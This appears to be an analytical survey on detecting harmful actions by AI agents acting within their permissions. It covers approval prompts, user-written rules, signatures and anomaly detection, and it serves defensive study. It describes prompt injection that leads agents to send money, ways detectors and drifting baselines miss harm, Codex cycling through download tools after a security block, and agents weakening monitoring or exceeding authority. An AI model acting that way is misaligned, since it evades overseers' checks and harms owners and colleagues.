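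The request in this example arrives as ordinary text, whereas Tymshare's user had to fill in a file name. The agent's response is also probabilistic, so the same email may work once and fail the next time. The service that receives the agent's request can't compensate for this. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (2025) points out that services that receive a user's credentials cannot distinguish the user's own actions from the agent's.

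Whether this agent counts as a confused deputy depends on the definition. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) requires that the user lack a right that the agent has, as when an employee without access to the personnel database asks a more privileged agent for everybody's salary. An agent with exactly its user's rights can never meet that condition. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes agents manipulated by planted text more broadly: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The broader version seems closer to Hardy's point, because the email's sender had no right to make payments and the agent used its own right for the sender's benefit.

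The agent that deleted the branches fits the description less well, because nobody tricked it. But it had the same underlying defect as the compiler. It held all of the user's rights when his request called for only some of them, and nothing in the delete command distinguished those from the rest.

Capabilities would stop the payment, because an agent with only a ticket to read the inbox has no payment ticket to pass on. They would help less with the branches, because the user would have to hand over a ticket for each branch he wanted to remove, and choosing the branches was most of the work he was trying to delegate.

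### Asking a person each time

Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before getting access and that leaves room for human judgment. An approval prompt is a prescript. In the matrix, the cell stays empty until the user clicks "approve", which grants the right for one action.

An approval prompt can in principle get around the identical-inputs argument, because the user's answer is a new input that can depend on anything he knows, including what he meant by "old branches". But this only helps if he reads the prompt, understands the command, and knows the relevant facts. If he doesn't know that a colleague is still using a branch, his approval is no evidence that the command won't disrupt the colleague's work.

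Claude Code originally asked users to approve every command and file change. Auto mode hands most of these approvals to a model. In its first post on the feature, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of the prompts and described the result as approval fatigue, in which people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%.

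A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if 97% of commands are harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of them. Anthropic concedes that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This suggests that people are able to say no. It is weaker evidence that they overlook dangerous commands, because a user may reject a safe plan just to have the work done differently.

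By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule by hand that allows some commands in Bash, the program that runs typed commands, without asking. According to Anthropic, 5% allow any command, and another 43% allow any command that starts an interpreter such as Python. The second kind of rule is nearly as broad as the first, since a Python program can delete files or start other programs. A quarter of interactive sessions begin with permission checks bypassed altogether. These users have replaced tiresome prompts with standing permission, so a harmful action that it covers runs without a prompt and violates no permission.

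### The 1,053 testers

To find out how often people miss a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked in a test environment. They knew they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

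The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier, a model that checks each action against the user's request and a list of dangers, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and the testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. Using both in sequence would have blocked 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone, and let 110 through.

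Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline looks like approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the main reason testers missed dangerous commands, because they missed about five in six even early in a session. Perhaps they didn't read the prompts or didn't understand them.

Or perhaps the testers didn't much care, since they were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose in a test environment. A programmer whose own files are at stake may well look more closely, so 13.6% is a poor estimate of what such a programmer would catch. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, unlike the branch deletion, which is dangerous only if the user meant something else.

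Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the results when it announced that auto mode would become the default. It doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier blocked in the study. The 89% is hard to judge without that figure, because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but also has limitations. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and a model graded the harm in each. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions, counting only harm at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in their tasks or habits. Anthropic still recommends that people personally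 review high-stakes changes to live systems. Its results reflect how people usually click through prompts, and a careful reviewer may do far better.

### Rules that users write in advance

People who tire of prompts might do better to decide once, beforehand, what an agent may do, in words they understand. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an AI agent through the same simulated day of 18 scripted actions involving email, a trip to the airport and follow-up work. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions, buying a $25 lounge pass, or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

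One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model review first | User-written rules |
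|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between user-written rules and model review was 14.5 points, but it was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

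The rules failed mainly because they left most decisions to the user. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Users approved 133 of the 199 overreach actions they were prompted about, while only 15 overreach actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Private information was the clearest missed opportunity. Every action of that kind in the simulated day was overreach, so "never" would have blocked no legitimate actions, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. They couldn't have known this when they wrote the rule, which is the same problem of foresight that least privilege has.

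The model-review group may be the most instructive for anyone designing a detector. The model referred all seven overreach actions to the user, along with three necessary ones, so it missed no overreach. Users still approved 46.1% of the overreach, which shows that a detector that relies on prompts to stop overreach also depends on how users answer them.

Some of the approved overreach may have been harmless. Yan counted an action as overreach if it went beyond the assigned task, but a user who sees an offer of $12 travel insurance may decide that he wants it. His approval then authorises the purchase, and no harm has occurred. The same is probably true of calling the airport to confirm the flight, which at least 84% of each group approved. But some approvals went against what people had said they wanted. Before the simulated day, participants had judged a few example actions. Those in the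 rules group later saw prompts for 56 overreach actions that they had said the agent should never take, and they approved 24 of them.

Yan's participants blocked a much larger share than Anthropic's testers did. Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, each describing the action in plain language, with the data, recipient or amount involved. That probably helped, though the studies differ in too many other ways for a direct comparison. Yan's study was artificial, with no real money or messages at stake and sessions of about 11 minutes. Yan recruited some of the rules group later, without random assignment, but the original randomised sample gave a similar result.

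Yan suggests that software could learn narrower rules from a user's answers. For instance, after the user approves several messages to the same person, it could offer to allow all messages to that person and keep asking about everyone else. This would reduce the number of prompts without allowing messages to everyone. But if the user approved the earlier messages without reading the prompts, the new rule would turn those unconsidered approvals into a standing permission.

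## Why do attack signatures miss them?

A signature starts with an attack that somebody has already seen. An analyst examines the malicious file or the record of the intrusion for a feature that harmless files and events lack, and writes it down as a pattern. The analyst's company sends the pattern to its customers, and scanners on their machines check new files and events for it.

The documentation of YARA, a tool for writing such patterns, contains a short example. The rule is for a piece of malware called silent_banker and consists of three strings. Strings *a* and *b* are sequences of 11 and 14 bytes, and string *c* is the alphabet in scrambled order, "UVODFRYSIHLNWPEJXQZAKCBGMT". For any file *f*:

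report(*f*) = "silent_banker" if *f* contains *a*, *b* or *c*, otherwise nothing

An ordinary program is very unlikely to contain 26 letters in exactly that order, so a match is good evidence of the malware. But the rule tests only for the strings. A saved copy of the documentation page would also match, because it contains string *c*, and a new version of the malware without any of the three strings would not match.

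A signature for the deleted branches would be hard to write because harmless cleanups leave the same commands in the log. A rule that matched the delete command would raise an alarm every time a programmer removed an old branch.

### New attacks and ordinary actions

A scanner misses a new attack because nobody has analysed it yet. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, described a hypothetical virus that always puts 1234567 in the first line of the programs it infects. A defender can stop it by refusing to run any program that begins that way. An attacker who knows about the check can change the line to 123456 and get through until the defender adds a second rule. The defender can keep adding rules for new versions, but only after each one appears.

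Malicious instructions for AI agents are harder to keep up with, because anyone can reword a sentence. OpenClaw scans the add-ons, called skills, that people publish for its agent. It warns that a skill that uses ordinary language to make an agent do harm "won't trigger a virus signature". Once somebody has identified such a skill, however, a scanner can recognise exact copies of it.

Waiting for an analyst doesn't help with an action that is harmful only in some places. Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Owner-Harm*, a paper on agents that damage the interests of whoever deploys them, give the example of forwarding an email to an outside address. If the owner counts the recipient among his trusted contacts, this is routine. For another owner it is a leak. They write the general point as:

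∃ *c*, O₁, O₂: Harmful(*c*, O₁) and not Harmful(*c*, O₂)

Here *c* is the content of an action, and O₁ and O₂ are two owners. After a leak, an analyst could describe the event perfectly and still have no signature to send to other customers, since some of them may write to the recipient's address every day. The company that suffered the leak could block the address, but that would be a rule about its own business relations, and it would help only if the same recipient turned up again.

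Software that scans outgoing messages for confidential data has a similar weakness. It can recognise a credit card number by its format, but it can't recognise a client list as confidential unless the company has identified it as such. Signatures are poorly suited to detecting misuse by insiders, which security guidance has long included in the scope of intrusion detection. *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (2007), a bulletin from NIST, the American standards institute, lists authorised users who misuse their privileges as one cause of incidents.

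Zhang and Jiang's proposition is that any classifier that sees only the content of actions, and not the owner's resources, trusted contacts and authorisations, will miss some harms that depend on them. This is false as stated, because a classifier that flags every action misses none. The identical-inputs argument about permissions supports a weaker claim, that if an action is harmful for O₁ and harmless for O₂, the classifier must either miss the harm to O₁ or raise a false alarm for O₂.

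Signatures are even less able than access rules to separate these harms from harmless activity. A permission check can use the account and the object, and each company can fill in its own access matrix. A signature that a security company distributes has to classify the same activity the same way everywhere. The people who write it will generally choose to miss the harm, because catching it would also mean raising an alarm for every harmless case. If three in 10,000 emails of a certain kind are leaks, a rule that flags all of them has a precision of 0.03%.

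### Cohen's theorem

Cohen also proved that no program can tell viruses from all other programs without error. He defined a virus as a program that infects other programs. Suppose somebody has written a perfect detector, D, which correctly answers whether any given program is a virus. A programmer can then write a program, CV, that begins by running D on CV itself.

- If D answers "virus", CV infects nothing, so it isn't a virus and D was wrong.
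- If D answers "not a virus", CV infects other programs, so it is a virus and D was wrong again.

A perfect D therefore cannot exist. The theorem resembles Shi and colleagues' theorem about predicting permission violations, and neither explains well why harm within permissions goes undetected.

The theorem is about questions with a definite answer that depends only on the program. CV either infects other programs or it doesn't, whoever owns the computer, but no single method can determine whether a program infects others for every possible program. Defenders can work within this limit. Cohen himself says that some detection scheme exists for any particular virus, and that people might accept many false alarms and some misses in return for catching a large number of viruses. Evans (2017) likewise concludes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that defenders should look for methods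 that work well, even though none can work perfectly.

Any programmer can work out what the branch deletion will do without a perfect D. The command will delete the branches that match the pattern, and the programmer can list them beforehand. But the programmer can't tell from the command whether a colleague still needs one of them. Even unlimited computing power wouldn't help, because that information isn't in the program.

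Cohen came closer to this problem when he considered detecting viruses by their behaviour. A virus uses the same operating system services as other programs, and these services "are legitimate in legitimate uses", so a detector needs a definition of legitimate use. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself is a virus by Cohen's definition, because it modifies another program to include an evolved version of itself, but users wouldn't want a scanner to stop it. Cohen went on to argue that detection by behaviour is undecidable too, but even if the computation were easy, someone would still have to define legitimate use.

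### Intruders who use the administrator's tools

Conventional security has an established example of attacks made of ordinary actions, called "living off the land", in which intruders use the administrative tools already on a system instead of bringing malicious software. The American cybersecurity agency CISA (2024) published guidance on it with other agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, Britain and New Zealand.

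According to the guidance, these intrusions leave few of the usual traces, such as the file names and fingerprints of known malware. The attackers use the same tools that administrators use legitimately, so security products may treat those tools as safe. CISA's testers, who attack organisations to find weaknesses, often work this way, and the defenders rarely detect them. The agencies say there is no foolproof way to prevent or detect the technique.

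A better signature would fix some of the misses. Intruders can write a known command in an unusual but equivalent form, and a defender who learns the new form can add it to the list. A better signature would not help when an intruder and an administrator run exactly the same command. In those cases, CISA recommends measures that depend on local knowledge, such as recording what normal use looks like on each network and restricting who may run the tools.

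Most of these intrusions aren't strictly harm within permissions, because the intruder first has to break in or use an account that nobody gave him. Defenders may have a chance to catch him at that step. A dishonest administrator already has access, so a detector would have to find him from ordinary commands alone.

### Old rules and coding agents

Signatures also flag work that nobody meant as an attack. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examines seven days of data from June 2026, which the company's security software collected on customers' Windows machines running coding agents. The software's rules describe behaviour, such as decrypting stored passwords, rather than strings in a file. They still count as signatures here because each is a stored description of something attackers do.

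By number of machines, credential access accounted for 56.2% of the cases in which a rule blocked something an agent had started, and suspicious ways of running programs accounted for 28.8%. In one case, an agent automating a web browser decrypted the browser's stored data. Sophos considers this almost certainly benign but thinks it was right for the rule to fire. Another rule was written more than five years ago to catch malicious scripts that disguised their commands with a text-formatting trick. Agents now write scripts with similar formatting, so Sophos has had to narrow the rule.

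In one case, OpenAI's Codex tried to install the programming language Python by downloading the installer from Python's official website. It used a built-in Windows tool that attackers also use for downloads, and Sophos's software blocked the attempt. Codex tried several variations over the next ten minutes, then switched to a second built-in tool, which the software also blocked. Sophos says that changing methods after a block used to distinguish a live intruder from a simple script, but harmless agents now do it routinely.

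The Hacker News (2026), reporting the findings in July, stressed that what has changed is who produces these signals. To see why this matters, suppose a rule matches ten intruders and one administrator each month. Its precision is 10/11, or about 91%. If coding agents then add 90 harmless matches a month, the precision falls to 10/101, or about 10%. The rule still catches all ten intruders, but the people who answer its alarms have much less reason to take each one seriously.

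Sophos published how the alarms divide among categories, but not what share of agent activity triggers them or how many concerned real harm. It describes the work as a first look and says the shift is not yet large. It also can't always tell whether an action was harmless. In one case, Cursor tried to place a script in the Windows startup folder, and Sophos could not confirm why. Whether Codex's persistence was harmless is also debatable, since a user who wants Python installed may not want an agent to keep looking for a way past the security software.

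Exempting well-known agents from the rules they trigger most often would reduce the false alarms, but the exemption would also cover an agent hijacked through prompt injection. Sophos suggests adjusting some rules and leaving others as they are, on the grounds that certain actions are risky whoever performs them.

### The Owner-Harm experiments

Zhang and Jiang tested how well a defence built around one kind of harm works on another. Their system, Nous, checks an agent's actions in four layers:

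1. A set of 46 fixed rules blocks known bad actions.
2. A filter lets trivially harmless actions skip the next layer.
3. A language model judges the remaining actions, with a majority vote over three answers.
4. A verifier with six fixed rules inspects the contents of files and sequences of tool calls for signs of an attack that the earlier layers let through.

Zhang and Jiang ran it on two existing benchmarks. AgentHarm contains 176 harmful scenarios, such as cybercrime and harassment, and 176 harmless ones. AgentDojo tests prompt injection in simulated banking, travel, office and Slack environments. In its 27 injection tasks, an attacker plants text meant to make the agent do something like transfer money to the attacker. For comparison, they also ran qwen-turbo, a general language model, on both benchmarks with a short prompt and no special training.

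| | Harmful AgentHarm scenarios caught | AgentDojo injection tasks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Nous | 100% | 14.8% (4 of 27) |
| General language model | 62.7% | 59.3% (16 of 27) |

Zhang and Jiang blame the fixed rules for Nous's poor results on AgentDojo. If the harms there were harder for any detector to recognise, the general model should also have done much worse, but its score fell by only 3.4 percentage points. The rules came from patterns Zhang and Jiang had found in AgentHarm, such as running a script or opening a suspicious file. Agents in AgentDojo do damage by sending money, sending email or changing a calendar. No rule mentioned those tools, so the rules alone caught one task in 27.

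The rules had become tied to one environment, and this part of the failure looks like an ordinary missing signature. Adding a rule for the money-transfer tool would still leave out the context needed to tell which transfers are harmful. A rule that blocked every transfer would make a banking agent useless, and a narrower rule would need to identify the wrong recipients. One of the tasks that Nous missed was a payment of a plausible amount to an account that looked like a valid payee.

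The comparison with the general model is less direct than it looks in the table. On AgentHarm, the model judged the agent's planned action, but on AgentDojo, Zhang and Jiang showed it the goal of the planted instruction. Sending somebody's passport details to a stranger sounds harmful in almost any context, whereas a detector in real use may see only an ordinary-looking message to an unfamiliar address. Nous also already had a language model in its third layer, which caught only three cases beyond the one caught by the fixed rules, so the narrowness of the rules can't explain the whole gap.

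The general model also raised more false alarms on AgentHarm, flagging 28 of the 176 harmless scenarios (15.9%), while Nous flagged none. On AgentDojo, Nous wrongly blocked only two of 97 legitimate tasks. Zhang and Jiang give no false positive rate for the general model there, so it may have reached its 59.3% while interrupting many legitimate tasks. That score and Nous's 14.8% are also imprecise because they are based on only 27 tasks. The 95% confidence interval for Nous's score runs from 5.9% to 32.5%, though even the upper end is far below its score on AgentHarm.

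A smaller follow-up test removed the task description and gave the general model only the tool's name and parameters. The model's detection rate fell to 8.3% on AgentDojo and 30.0% on AgentHarm. This fits the idea that detectors need context, but the test used only 12 AgentDojo tasks and 15 AgentHarm scenarios. The 30.0% is also puzzling, because no whole number of scenarios out of 15 equals 30%.

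Together, the results are decent evidence that fixed rules transfer badly between environments. They also suggest that harm to an agent's owner is at least partly detectable, since a general model recognised most of the attackers' aims when it could read them. It is still unknown how many it would recognise from the actions alone.

### The verifier and the definition of harm

The verifier, Nous's fourth layer, caught nothing extra on AgentDojo. Its rules look for suspicious text in files and for certain sequences of commands, and the AgentDojo attacks left neither. But on a benchmark that Zhang and Jiang built themselves, with 300 harmful and 150 harmless scenarios, it raised the share of harms caught from 75.3% to 85.3%, with the false positive rate unchanged at 3.3%.

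All 30 additional catches were cases of hijacking, in which an attacker takes control of the agent, and they raised detection in that category from 26 of 60 cases to 56. The verifier added nothing in the categories closest to the deleted branches, so Nous still caught only 64.3% of asset destruction cases and 70.0% of cases in which an agent exceeded its authority. This is as one would expect, because the verifier is itself a small set of signatures that can recognise the marks of an attacker's text, and there is no such text when an agent is merely overeager.

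Zhang and Jiang built this benchmark after tuning Nous, and one of them labelled every scenario alone. They are candid that the results are a diagnosis of their system and no independent test. The labels also depend on what counts as harm, and their formal definition doesn't settle that. An agent's actions harm the owner if they help cause a change from state *s*₀ to state *s*′ in which the owner is worse off:

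U(*s*′) < U(*s*₀)

U is the owner's utility, a measure of how good a state is for him. If he asks an agent to pay the electricity bill, he has less money afterwards, so by this definition the agent has harmed him, unless U already counts the unpaid bill as a debt. The definition can also miss real losses. If an agent accepts a settlement of $5,000 when the other side would have paid $20,000, the owner is better off than before, so by this definition he has not been harmed.

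The earlier comparison with what would have happened otherwise handles both cases. Without the payment, the owner would have faced a late fee or lost his electricity, and with a better negotiation he would have had $15,000 more. But a detector can't infer either alternative from the action alone, so the improved definition needs even more context than the original. Neither definition covers harm to a third party, such as a colleague whose branch disappears while the agent's owner loses nothing.

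Zhang and Jiang also ran Nous for 11 days alongside an existing rule-based system in a company's live agents, over 30,204 calls. Nous flagged 157 calls that the older rules had passed. In most of those they reviewed, an agent had read something and then sent it to a recipient outside the owner's circle of trust. Nous also wrongly blocked four calls to legitimate internal addresses. A signature can't separate these kinds of cases, and the low number of false alarms is encouraging. But the reviewer was Nous's developer, who checked only a sample of the 157 and knew what Nous had decided in each case.

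## Can unusual behaviour reveal them?

Anomaly detection flags departures from a baseline of ordinary behaviour, so it can detect harms that nobody has seen before. Unlike a shared signature, the baseline can differ between companies or users.

James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980) proposed looking for unusual behaviour in the logs that a customer's computers already kept for accounting. The report names three kinds of internal threat: masqueraders, who use somebody else's account; legitimate users, who misuse their own access; and clandestine users, who can evade logging. It predicted that better access controls would make logs more important, because logs would be almost the only way to detect actions that are "authorized but excessive".

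A masquerader, who uses someone else's account, is easier to catch than a legitimate user who misuses his own access. The masquerader's activity adds to the real user's, so the account shows extra use, perhaps at odd hours. The legitimate user may show no extra use. James P. Anderson Co. expected to detect him if he copied large numbers of records or opened files unrelated to his job, but doubted that any statistical method would catch someone who took two extra records or printed Snoopy calendars.

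In 1987, Dorothy Denning turned the idea into a general model that did not depend on a particular computer or type of intrusion. In this model, a program keeps a profile of each user, compares new log entries with that profile, reports anomalies, and updates the profile as habits change. By 1995, Los Alamos National Laboratory was monitoring users of its Cray supercomputers in much this way. *A Progress Report on UNICOS Misuse Detection at Los Alamos* (Thompson, Jackson and colleagues, 1995) describes a system that compared users' activity with historical profiles in near real time and also tested it against rules written by experts.

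### Forty deleted branches

A simple detector of this kind works in four steps:

1. Its designer chooses something to measure, such as the number of branches a user deletes each week.
2. The program records a profile, here the mean μ and the standard deviation σ, which measures how much the number varies.
3. It scores each new value *x* by its distance from the mean: *z* = (*x* − μ)/σ.
4. It raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. James P. Anderson Co. chose 2.58 standard deviations in either direction.

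Suppose that over ten weeks a user deleted 0, 1, 2, 1, 3, 0, 2, 1, 2 and 3 branches. The mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation about 1.08, so the alarm goes off at five deletions (1.5 + 2.58 × 1.08 ≈ 4.3). If his agent then deletes 40 branches in a week, *z* is about 36. The profile therefore flags a cleanup that neither the access matrix nor a signature could single out. The alarm could save the branches only if the program ran early enough, and James P. Anderson Co.'s prototype, which processed the logs once a day, would be too late.

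The alarm would be the same if the team had agreed to remove 40 old branches. If the agent deleted only three branches, all of which colleagues still needed, *z* would be 1.4 and there would be no alarm. It would be better to track deletions of branches that somebody else created. Most users probably never make one, so even one would stand out. But somebody has to think of that measure beforehand.

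The threshold also produces false alarms. In a normal, bell-shaped distribution, 1% of values lie more than 2.58 standard deviations from the mean, although James P. Anderson Co. wrote that such a value is "out in the five percent range". Even at 1%, a company that checks five such measures for each of 200 users every week should expect about ten alarms a week from chance alone.

### Fifty Unix users

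Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues (2001) tested six detectors on human users in *Computer Intrusion*. They recorded 15,000 commands from each of about 70 users of Unix, an operating system that people can control by typing commands. They chose 50 users as targets and used the other 20 as intruders. Each target's first 5,000 commands were the baseline. The team split the rest into blocks of 100 and inserted blocks from the intruders, without telling the people running the detectors where.

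| Method | What raises suspicion | Intruder blocks caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | Commands that are new for this user and rare among the others | 39.4% | 1.4% |
| IPAM | Commands that are hard to predict from the previous one | 41.1% | 2.7% |
| Hybrid multistep Markov | Unfamiliar longer sequences | 49.3% | 3.2% |
| Sequence-Match | Runs of ten commands unlike earlier runs | 36.8% | 3.7% |
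| Compression | Text that compresses differently from the user's earlier commands | 34.2% | 5.0% |
| Bayes one-step Markov | Unfamiliar steps from one command to the next | 69.3% | 6.7% |

Four of the methods were meant to have a false positive rate of 1%, but none achieved it. The methods also had different blind spots. One intruder seems to have used commands that his target had used before, but in an unfamiliar order. Suspicion scores jumped for half the methods and fell for the other half.

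Maxion and Townsend (2002), in *Masquerade Detection Using Truncated Command Lines*, did better on the same data with a technique also used to sort news articles by topic. It compares how likely a block of commands is to come from the user with how likely it is to come from anybody else. They report a 56% improvement in detection at a false positive rate of 1.3%. If that is relative to the 39.4% in the table, the technique caught about 61% of the intruder blocks.

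Maxion and Townsend also criticised the experiment's design. Schonlau and colleagues gave different intruders to different targets, and 21 of the 50 targets had none, so a miss could be due to the target, the intruder or the method. For the four methods Maxion and Townsend examined, 14% to 21% of the hits came from recognising the same intruder repeatedly.

For harm within permissions, a bigger limitation is that the experiment included no harmful behaviour. The "intruders" were ordinary people doing their own work, which Schonlau and colleagues chose as a worst case because real intruders might behave more strangely. The detectors had to tell one person from another. That helps against a stolen password, but not against a police officer who sells a licence-plate search, because the person using the account hasn't changed. Maxion and Townsend describe such an insider as someone who "masquerades"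 as himself, and give the example of Robert Hanssen, the FBI agent who used the agency's computers to find information that he sold.

*Masquerade Attack Detection Using a Search Behavior Modeling Approach* reports a much better result, catching every masquerader in its data with a false positive rate of 1.4% (another version of the work gives 0.1%). But the method has the same limitation. It models how people search a computer, which makes sense for strangers because they have to look around for anything worth taking, but an employee who already knows where the client list is doesn't need to search.

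### Looking for insiders

The American military research agency DARPA tried to find insiders more directly. Its programme Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales (ADAMS) began in 2011, cost $35 million and ended in August 2014. One of its targets was any government employee who "abuses access privileges to share classified information". PRODIGAL, a system within the programme, was meant to search emails, text messages and server logs, and send analysts the five most serious threats each day.

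ADAMS is weak evidence that the approach works on insiders. A final report published in 2015 describes a system that identified vandals and other malicious users in data from Wikipedia, the news site Slashdot and elsewhere. A vandal's edits are public, and other editors soon label them as vandalism. Researchers don't get such labels for an employee who copies secret files, because the employee hides the copying.

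Real cases are also scarce because, as Schonlau and colleagues mention, organisations are reluctant to release data that would amount to admitting a breach. Many researchers therefore use synthetic logs from the CERT division at Carnegie Mellon University, in which simulated employees do their normal work and a few follow an insider-threat scenario. Researchers can compare detectors fairly on these logs, but real offices are messier than simulated ones, and a high score partly reflects how well a detector fits the designers' idea of an insider.

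### Four true alarms among a hundred

A detector that catches most harm may still raise mostly false alarms, because harmful actions are rare. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked this out with Bayes' theorem. Let *p* be the base rate, *d* the share of harmful actions that the detector catches, and *f* the false positive rate. Then:

precision = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

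Suppose that 5 actions in 10,000 are harmful, and that a detector catches 90% of them and flags 1% of the harmless ones. For every 10,000 actions, it raises an average of 4.5 true alarms and 99.95 false ones. Its precision is 4.5/104.45, or about 4.3%, which means about 22 false alarms for every true one.

Catching all five harmful actions would raise the detector's precision only to 4.8%. For half of its alarms to be correct while it catches 90% of harmful actions, its false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.045%, or about one in 2,200 harmless actions.

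The same arithmetic applies to Schonlau's experiment, in which intruders supplied 4.74% of the data. At that base rate, the uniqueness method has a precision of about 58%. If only one block in a thousand came from an intruder, its precision would be under 3%.

Axelsson's example is a small office whose computers produce a million log entries a day. Two intrusions a day affect ten entries each. With a false positive rate of one in 100,000, 66% of alarms would be correct if the detector caught every intrusion, and 58% if it caught 70% of them. With a false positive rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be correct even if the detector caught every intrusion. When Axelsson compared published results with this standard, the anomaly detectors' false positive rates were at least ten times too high. But he had results from only one study of anomaly detection, and it was already several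 years old.

Axelsson found no experiments in computer security on how many false alarms people will tolerate, but research on operators of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested to him that most operators would lose faith in a system well before half its alarms were false.

The calculation applies to a detector that judges each action separately, but an insider who copies files for a month leaves many traces. Axelsson himself says that his example fits quick attacks better than a masquerader who stays for a while. A company that scores each of 200 users once a week, with the same false positive rate of 1%, gets about two false alarms a week and can investigate both, though a weekly score would come too late to stop a deletion.

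Another option is to limit the number of alarms, as PRODIGAL would have done with its five threats a day. This protects the analysts' time but doesn't make the alarms more accurate, and on most days all five people flagged might be innocent. A designer can also look for events that almost never happen innocently, such as someone opening a decoy file.

The base rate may also be higher for AI agents than for employees. Agents seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions. If that were the base rate, a detector with the same 90% detection rate and 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of about 64%. The base-rate problem may therefore be less severe for agents, provided that a detector can achieve those two rates on them.

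### Unusual and harmful

Employees do unusual things for good reasons, such as starting a new project, covering for a colleague on leave, or closing the accounts at the end of the year. James P. Anderson Co.'s design reported any new combination of files as an event, so somebody's first day on a new project would have set off an alarm. The company could reply that the alarm was only meant to start an inquiry by a security officer, which is reasonable as long as the officer has time for the inquiries. The base rate matters here too, because if harm is rare, most of the inquiries will be into harmless behaviour.

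The opposite problem, harm that looks ordinary, is harder to solve. Helman and Liepins (1993), in *Statistical foundations of audit trail analysis for the detection of computer misuse*, treated legitimate use and misuse as two random processes that generate transactions. They proved that the degree of difference between the two processes limits how accurate any detector can be.

A simple version of the bound shows why. Let A be the set of transactions that a detector flags, M(A) the probability that a misuse falls in A, and N(A) the probability that a legitimate transaction does. M(A) is the share of misuse caught and N(A) is the false positive rate, so:

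*d* − *f* = M(A) − N(A)

If the two processes give every set the same probability, this difference is zero whatever the detector flags. Suppose a dishonest officer's paid searches have the same mix of plates, hours and districts as his honest ones. Then a detector that catches 90% of the paid searches must also flag 90% of the honest ones. A better algorithm can't change this, but a new measurement might. If a call from a dispatcher precedes most honest searches and few paid ones, a detector with access to call records can use them to help distinguish the two.

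In practice the two processes usually differ somewhat, for example when an insider takes more data than his job requires. But someone who knows what a detector treats as normal can stay within those limits.

### When the baseline moves

Most systems update their profiles because a fixed profile soon becomes wrong, but the updates can make behaviour that should be flagged look normal. For example, suppose the profile of the user who deleted 0 to 3 branches a week always covers the latest ten weeks, and he gradually hands more of his tidying to an agent. His weekly totals become 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 10, 12, 14, 16, 19, 23, 27, 32 and 38. None of them raises an alarm, because each new total increases both the mean and the standard deviation. By the following week the threshold has risen to about 45, so the 40 deletions that scored 36 at the start would now pass.

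Nobody in this example is trying to deceive the detector, but Axelsson also lists the case where an attacker deliberately trains a detector to treat his activities as normal.

Leaving suspicious data out of the updates is an obvious remedy, but it caused the opposite problem for Schonlau and colleagues. Excluding high-scoring blocks tended to lower the average score in the baseline, and the threshold fell with it, until ordinary variation started to look like an intrusion. This hurt the compression method so much that it worked better without updates, and Sequence-Match also worked better without them. Updating helped the uniqueness and hybrid methods, even though some intruders' commands may have entered their baselines.

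A designer can also keep the original baseline and compare both the latest week and the gradual trend with it. This would catch the rise from 3 to 38, but it would also keep raising alarms about a user whose job has legitimately changed until somebody approves a new baseline.

### Sommer and Paxson

In 2010, the network-security researchers Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why detectors based on machine learning were so rarely used in real networks despite so much academic research on them. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to what it has seen than at finding something new. Spam filters, for instance, learn from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, whereas an anomaly detector learns only what is normal and has to treat everything else as suspect.

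They gave other reasons too. Mistakes do more harm in intrusion detection than in, say, product recommendation. Network traffic varies so much that it is hard to say what is normal. And a detector may correctly report a deviation without showing the operator what it means. An administrator who sees a score of 36 for deleted branches learns that the number of deletions was unusual, but still has to find out whether anybody needed the branches.

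Sommer and Paxson, writing about network traffic, did not rule out learned detectors. They recommended choosing a narrow, clearly defined target and studying closely what the detector picks up. By that standard, a profile of how often each user deletes other people's branches is more promising than a general score for "unusual behaviour".

### Agents without a history

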